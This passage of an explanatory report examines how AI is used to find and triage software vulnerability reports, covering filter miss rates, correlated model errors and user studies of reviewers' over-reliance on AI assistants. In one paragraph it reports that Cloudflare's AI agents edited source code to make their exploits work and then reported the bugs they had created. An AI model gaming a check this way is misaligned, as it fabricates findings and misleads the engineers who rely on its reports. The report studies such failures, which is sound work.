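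The pilot used MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026), its AI agents first work out how an attacker could reach the code. "Auditor" agents then flag possible flaws, and "debater" agents try to refute them. MDASH uses several models, including a separate one for the opposing view, and treats a finding as more credible if the debaters can't refute it. It then groups findings that describe the same flaw and tries to prove that the remaining ones are exploitable.

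A finding could drop out of this process because it was false, a duplicate or too minor to report, or because the flaw was real but the system failed to prove it. The pilot's totals don't show how many findings dropped out for each reason.

GitHub Security Lab, which does its own audits separately from the pilot, generally leaves out less severe findings on purpose. Lab researcher Peter Stöckli says in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that a person validates every report before it goes out, so that GitHub, not the maintainer, has to deal with false findings. Each report includes a proof of concept. The researchers usually send the report from their own accounts, answer questions and help test the fix. Stöckli says maintainers fix 95% of what the team reports.

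Microsoft ran MDASH on code with known flaws to measure how many it misses. It found 96% of past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all of them in another, InfoQ (2026) reports. Those flaws may have been in the models' training data, so Microsoft also tested MDASH on a driver that was less likely to be there because the company had never released it and uses it in job interviews. MDASH found all 21 planted flaws and raised no false alarms, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In May, Microsoft announced 16 new Windows vulnerabilities found with MDASH, but it didn't publish the system's usual rate of false alarms or how many candidates the 16 came from.

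### Counting the real reports among the rejections

A company can estimate how many real reports its filter loses by having people review a random sample of the rejections. Suppose an AI system rejects 700 of 1,000 reports, and engineers accept 100 of the other 300. The engineers then draw 100 of the 700 rejections at random and examine them as thoroughly as if no AI had seen them. If three turn out to be real, the best estimate for all the rejections is

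3/100 × 700 = 21

The system would then have rejected 21 of 121 real reports, or about 17%. Because this estimate is based on only three cases, the true number of rejected real reports could plausibly be from about 4 to 60. Even if the engineers found no real report in the sample, the rejected reports could still include about 20 real ones. At 45 minutes per report, checking the sample would take 75 hours, compared with 525 hours for all 700.

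The sample has to be random. If the engineers looked only at rejections with a high claimed severity, as Anthropic's outside firms mostly do with findings, they would learn little about the rest. They also shouldn't see the AI's verdict, or ideally the reporter's name, before making their own judgement. Zheng and colleagues compared 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%. Some of those differences may have been justified, since programmes have different rules, but the result suggests reviewers partly judge the reporter. A filter tuned to agree with past decisions could copy this habit, which would raise its agreement rate.

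Neither Elastic nor Splunk says it reviews a random sample of rejected reports. Elastic could get some of the same information by tracking how often its engineers overrule a recommendation to reject, although they see the AI's reasoning first. Elastic says a person makes the final call on every report, but it describes that step only for reports that enter its own system, so it is less clear what happens to those that HackerOne's filter stops.

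The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare uses AI to search its own code for bugs. It doesn't claim a miss rate because, according to its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), nobody has a complete list of the real bugs in a codebase. That is a good reason for bugs the search never noticed, but it doesn't apply to findings that one stage raised and a later stage rejected, because Cloudflare could keep those and review a sample.

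A filter might reject a real finding because its AI agents lack the tools to prove it. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof of concept as fake, but it lets agents request the tools they need to build one. One agent, for example, asked for a machine running the FreeBSD operating system so that it could confirm a flaw. Cloudflare records these requests and repeats the task once someone has supplied what was missing.

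### When similar models write and judge a report

Nearly all the reports in these queues now involve AI, so the model reviewing a report is often the same as, or similar to, the one that wrote it. If the first model wrongly reported that an attacker could reach a function, the reviewing model may accept the same faulty argument. In the multiple-choice test by Kim and colleagues, when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer.

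A second AI review helps less when both models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. If the second model accepted 60% of the false claims the first accepted, that share would rise to 12%.

Models may also overrate AI-written work. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. If the same held for vulnerability reports, an AI filter would overrate polished AI reports and underrate clumsy but correct human ones. But Epoch took its tasks from its own research, so the size of any such bias in triage is unknown.

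Cloudflare uses one model to find flaws and a different one to judge them. Splunk does the same when a second model is available, and otherwise runs the same model twice in isolation. Elastic's two reviews both use Claude and apply the same product rules, so the second review will probably repeat any mistake caused by a wrong rule. The second review also scrutinizes recommendations to accept unlikely types of report more closely, which helps filter out bad reports but could lead Elastic to reject more valid ones.

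Running code is a more independent check, provided the AI can't tamper with the test. Cloudflare's agents have edited a program's source code to make their attack work, then reported the bug they had created. The company now runs each proof of concept against the original code. It also uses ordinary software, rather than another model, to confirm that the files named in a finding exist.

Elastic's virtual machines provide a similar check, but only for reports that pass the analysis. If both reviews wrongly reject a report, no test will reveal the mistake. Elastic could also run the reporters' steps for a random sample of rejected reports. At its stated cost of up to $4.90 per attempt, 100 tests would cost at most $490. A failed test wouldn't prove that the rejection was right, but an engineer would have reason to re-examine any report whose steps worked.

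### Whether recipients have a choice

Tod Beardsley, who used to lead CISA's vulnerability response section, thinks recipients of security reports have to use AI, whatever its faults. In runZero's *LLMs are dual use, so use them*, he argues that people can no longer triage, verify and fix bugs fast enough by themselves when bug reporters use AI. The number of CVE records had already risen every year for a decade before the latest models arrived.

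Beardsley would start by having a model check whether each report is new, because widely available tools keep finding the same bugs. The model could then draft a fix and search the rest of the code for similar mistakes. He expects imperfect results and warns that adding "make no mistakes" to a prompt doesn't help.

He explains why recipients need help but does not show how accurate that help is. Checking for duplicates is still a sensible first step, because the reviewer can compare the new report with the earlier one the model names. But if two reports describe similar crashes with different causes, a wrong match can hide a real vulnerability. Splunk's rule about a shared root cause guards against this.

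Matteo Collina, a maintainer of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, already reviews reports with an AI agent. The study of 120,918 bug reports would have missed this private use of AI. Collina writes in Adventures in Nodeland that he handles 20 to 40 reports a week. The agent fetches a report from HackerOne, and he repeatedly challenges its conclusions. Usually the agent ends up writing a long explanation of why the report doesn't describe a vulnerability, often for another AI to read. More rarely, he ends up convinced that the flaw is real.

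Most of this work is explaining that the reported behaviour is outside the software's threat model. Collina says he has accepted too many false reports in the past and would now rather push back too hard. With up to 40 reports a week, that may be the only way to keep up, but it makes him more likely to reject a real one. Repeatedly challenging an agent might also make it abandon a correct conclusion.

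Reporters can correct such a mistake by insisting, and Collina says some people and bots escalate until maintainers give in. But they also do this when a quick look at the threat model would show they are wrong, so persistence is weak evidence that a flaw is real. He is much more attentive once he realises a person is on the other side. This protects careful human researchers, but a real vulnerability reported by an unattended bot is more likely to get only the agent's review and his scepticism.

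## Experiments on report structure and AI assistance for reviewers

Even at Elastic and Splunk, where AI investigates a report first, a person reads the AI's conclusion and makes the decision. Researchers have tested whether arranging the report under fixed headings or adding an AI assistant helps people make such decisions. None of their experiments used vulnerability reports hundreds of lines long. The closest experiment had people judge short code-scanner warnings, half of which were false.

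### A report in five labelled sections

The fixed headings come from Mamede, Campos and colleagues' *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, presented at the ASE software engineering conference in 2025. Their tool starts with a warning from CodeQL, a scanner that searches code for risky patterns. A typical warning consists of a rule name, a line number and one technical sentence. GPT-4o then expands it into five sections. Here is the layout, filled in for the false report about image comments:

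| Section | Required content | Reviewer's question | The false comment report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | Type of flaw, location, severity | Where should I look, and how soon? | Buffer overflow, `src/comment.c`, line 43, critical |
| Summary | What the problem is, where it is, why it matters, how an attacker could use it | What is the claim, and would it be a vulnerability? | An image with a long comment overwrites memory |
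| Program analysis | How data gets from an untrusted source to the dangerous operation | Can an attacker reach the flaw? | From the image's comment to the copy on line 43 |
| Suggested fix | A code change and an explanation | What would repair it? | Reject comments longer than 256 bytes |
| Methodology | The tools and models used | What produced these claims? | An AI scanner |

Software checks that each section contains the required kinds of information, but not that it is true, so the comment report would pass. The program analysis section is the most likely to expose the mistake, because a complete path from the image to line 43 would include `read_comment()` and its 128-byte limit. But in the example that Mamede and colleagues print, this section covers only the start and end of the path. The layout also has no section for affected versions or a reproducer, both of which the Linux kernel's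 rules require.

### Where the 67% comes from

Twenty-five people, mostly graduate students and only four of them security experts, each tried to repair three C programs of about 100 lines. All three programs had the same kind of flaw, the use of memory that was no longer valid. Each person got a different kind of report for each program: a structured report, CodeQL's original warning, and a report from Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant.

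With the structured reports, participants needed 67% of the time they needed with CodeQL's warnings. The comparison counts only correct patches, and nobody wrote a correct patch with an Amazon Q report. The figure comes from a statistical model, which puts the repair time for the first program at 211 seconds with a structured report and 105 seconds more with CodeQL's:

211 / (211 + 105) ≈ 0.67

The estimate of 211 seconds has a standard error of 275 seconds, so the percentage is much less certain than it looks. For the second program, the same model gives an impossible repair time of minus 105 seconds with a structured report. The claim that structured reports saved some time is more believable than the claim that they saved a third.

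The clock also started only when participants reached the page that asked for a fix, after they had answered questions about the flaw. They did no better on those questions with structured reports than with CodeQL's warnings. The 67% saving is therefore in time spent on repair, not review. The most likely reason for it, which Mamede and colleagues also suggest, is that the structured reports proposed a fix and CodeQL's warnings did not.

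The suggested fix could also explain why more of the patches were correct. In the paper's results table, the odds of an incorrect rather than a correct patch were about five times as high with CodeQL's warnings, though the data fit anything from no difference to odds 27 times as high. The paper's text instead reports the same result for patches that removed the flaw but changed what the program did.

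Every program contained a real flaw, so the experiment did not test whether people can detect a false report. But two of the three Amazon Q reports were wrong, and four novices noticed this after working with the other two kinds of report. The programs always came in the same order, so these novices must have been on their third program, having already seen the same kind of flaw twice. Practice could explain their success just as well as the headings could. Mamede and colleagues don't say how many people believed the false reports.

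The experiment also does not show that headings help when a report is too long. The structured reports were longer than CodeQL's warnings but still fitted on about a page, so participants benefited from having more text. Several participants said, though, that clear sections made a report easier to skim. A direct test would give two groups the same 300-line report, with headings for only one group.

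### Judging warnings that may be false

Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a reviewer's in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*. They built a programming plug-in that uses AI to explain a scanner's warnings, and asked people whether each warning was real.

In a first study, 20 students and professionals judged warnings from screenshots that showed either an explanation by GPT-4 or the plain output of a scanner called Qodana. Their judgments were correct about 41% of the time with the AI explanation and 40% with the Qodana output, averaged over the two halves of the group. They still rated the AI explanations as clearer, and 13 of the 20 preferred them. Preference was a poor indicator of accuracy here, as it was with the AI drafts at Google.

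This study also found that requiring fixed headings sometimes led GPT-4 to explain a false warning as if it were a real vulnerability. A model that has to fill in a section on how an attacker would exploit the flaw will tend to describe an attack even when none is possible.

The researchers then redesigned the plug-in so that an AI agent must look up the scanner's rule and read the code before it writes anything. Its explanation opens with a one-sentence summary, followed by sections on what, why, where and how to fix, an arrangement adapted from Mamede's reports. Links lead to each step of the data's path through the code.

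Twenty-four people compared the redesign with an earlier version, which also used AI but generated its explanation from a single prompt. They had 15 minutes with each version to judge up to five warnings about a Java web application. Half of the ten warnings were false.

| | Earlier version | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, counting "unsure" as wrong | 46% | 53% |
| Correct verdicts, leaving out "unsure" | 56% | 63% |
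| Time per warning | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Real flaws for which people proposed a correct fix | 19% | 41% |

Someone who called every warning real would have been right half the time, so neither version made people good at the task. The differences in verdicts and time could easily be due to chance. The difference in fixes is larger but also not statistically significant (p = 0.069). It fits Mamede's experiment, where the reports' benefit was clearer for repairing flaws than for understanding them.

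The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. If the redesign really raised the share of correct verdicts from 46% to 53%, researchers would need roughly 800 verdicts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but participants gave 124 in total. Half of the participants had less than a year of Java experience, and 14 had never used this kind of scanner, so a maintainer who knows the code might do much better.

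The redesign could still mislead a reviewer because every explanation must include an attack scenario and the agent may not say whether it thinks the warning is real. If the agent found a check like the one in `read_comment()`, it would have no obvious place to report that the attack fails. A section for evidence against the warning would be a simple addition.

### How an assistant steers attention

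Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's answer without doing the check that would expose a mistake. It can also lead a reviewer to overlook things the assistant leaves out.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted flaws. Most of the flaws made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it work incorrectly. Some reviewers started without a review, some with one by GPT-4, and some with one that listed every planted flaw and that the researchers presented as AI-generated.

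| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted flaws on average. Developers who started from these reviews ended up with about half of the flaws, and developers without AI also found half. The AI-assisted developers mostly looked at the places GPT-4 had flagged and found few of the flaws it had missed. One flaw that GPT-4 missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

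The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. Many of those issues were real, if minor, so this figure doesn't measure how often they followed wrong advice. Neither kind of AI review saved time, not even the complete one, because people still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The developers appeared to work more slowly with AI reviews, but that could be due to chance.

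Wrong advice can also waste a lot of time. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues asked 48 people to figure out how two programs worked without seeing their original source code. Each person had AI help with one of the two. For one program, the AI reported a nonexistent buffer overflow to three participants. All three spent more than three times the average time on the functions concerned and included the overflow in their written solutions.

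The participants were not allowed to run the programs, so they couldn't check for a crash as a reviewer with a reproducer would. Any judgment of the false overflows should also account for the mistakes people make without AI. Of the 96 written solutions, 20 contained a misunderstanding, 10 with AI help and 10 without. Novices understood the programs about twice as fast with AI, while experts gained little.

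In *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025), 12 professional developers took an average of 29 seconds to sort each alert with an AI-based system, compared with 42 seconds with an ordinary scanner. Their trust in the alerts rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5. In separate tests, about 16% of the system's alerts were false. The gains in speed and trust are hard to interpret because they could come from better alerts or from developers no longer checking them.

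People can over-rely on AI without producing worse results. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) expect people who repair vulnerabilities with AI to produce more patches that pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place, so they add hidden security tests to catch these false fixes. In a pilot, eight doctoral students trusted the AI's output with little verification, yet none of their 16 AI-assisted submissions was a false fix, compared with two of the 16 they wrote without AI. The pilot is too small to settle the question, and the researchers plan a full trial with 60 freelance developers.

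### Warnings, instructions and links

One remedy is to warn people that the assistant may be wrong. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, tested this with 76 freelance developers writing password-storage code. Three of the four groups had an assistant the researchers had rigged to recommend MD5, an old method that lets attackers test password guesses very quickly. Of the developers who were warned about insecure recommendations, 32% still accepted the weak code. They believed it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

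Of these experiments, only this one reports how often people followed advice the researchers knew to be wrong. If reviewers behaved the same way with an assistant that misjudged ten reports in 100, they would accept about three of its mistakes despite the warning. Reviewing a report is a different task from writing password code, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

Instructions about the task may work better than general warnings. In another password experiment, *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues found that explicit security instructions steered developers who used AI towards secure results. For a reviewer, the equivalent might be "Find every caller of this function before you accept the verdict." That check exposes the false comment report, but a reviewer told only that "AI can make mistakes" would have to work out what to check.

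None of these experiments compared an assistant that states its uncertainty with one that doesn't. The warnings about MD5 come closest, and they suggest that a general disclaimer isn't enough. A note attached to one claim, such as "nobody has run this program", would at least show the reviewer where to look, but it's unknown whether reviewers would act on it.

Links to the code make checking easier, and most people used them. In Johnson's experiment, the redesigned plug-in logged the actions of 16 participants, and 11 of them jumped from a step in the explanation to the code, 106 times in all. Their ratings of trust in the tool hardly differed from those for the earlier version. Half the warnings were false, so people had no reason to believe all of them more. In interviews, participants tended to say that they based their trust on their own reading of the code, and that they valued the links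 for getting them there quickly. But the links did not measurably improve their verdicts.

Doing part of the work by hand may help too. In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, participants who read an AI summary of a function and then renamed the function themselves tended to understand the program faster. Having the AI insert names directly was not linked to faster understanding. Choosing a name forces a person to decide what the function does, but participants who already understood the program well may have renamed more functions.

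### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before they see the AI's, so that it can't narrow their search. They did not test this order, and they concede that it would not save time. Elastic's engineers instead see the AI's analysis first.

Developers may also resist the change. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two designs at the car-software company WirelessCar. One showed an AI review at the start, and the other let developers question an assistant when they wanted. Developers generally preferred to see the AI review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the code change was.

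There is also some evidence for using AI early. In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, people who asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it understood the programs faster than average. Their quick understanding could instead explain why they asked early, since someone who understands a function immediately has no reason to come back with more questions. Those participants mostly asked what the code did, and a reviewer could get that kind of help without seeing a verdict.

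An assistant could therefore show the location and the calling code first, and withhold its verdict until the reviewer has recorded one. For the comment report, it would open lines 40–45 and 71–76 and ask whether a long comment can reach the copy. This would fit Johnson's interviews, in which 20 of the 24 participants thought the final judgment should stay with the developer. The reviewer would still have to do the checking, so the method makes most sense for reports where a wrong rejection would leave a serious flaw in the software.
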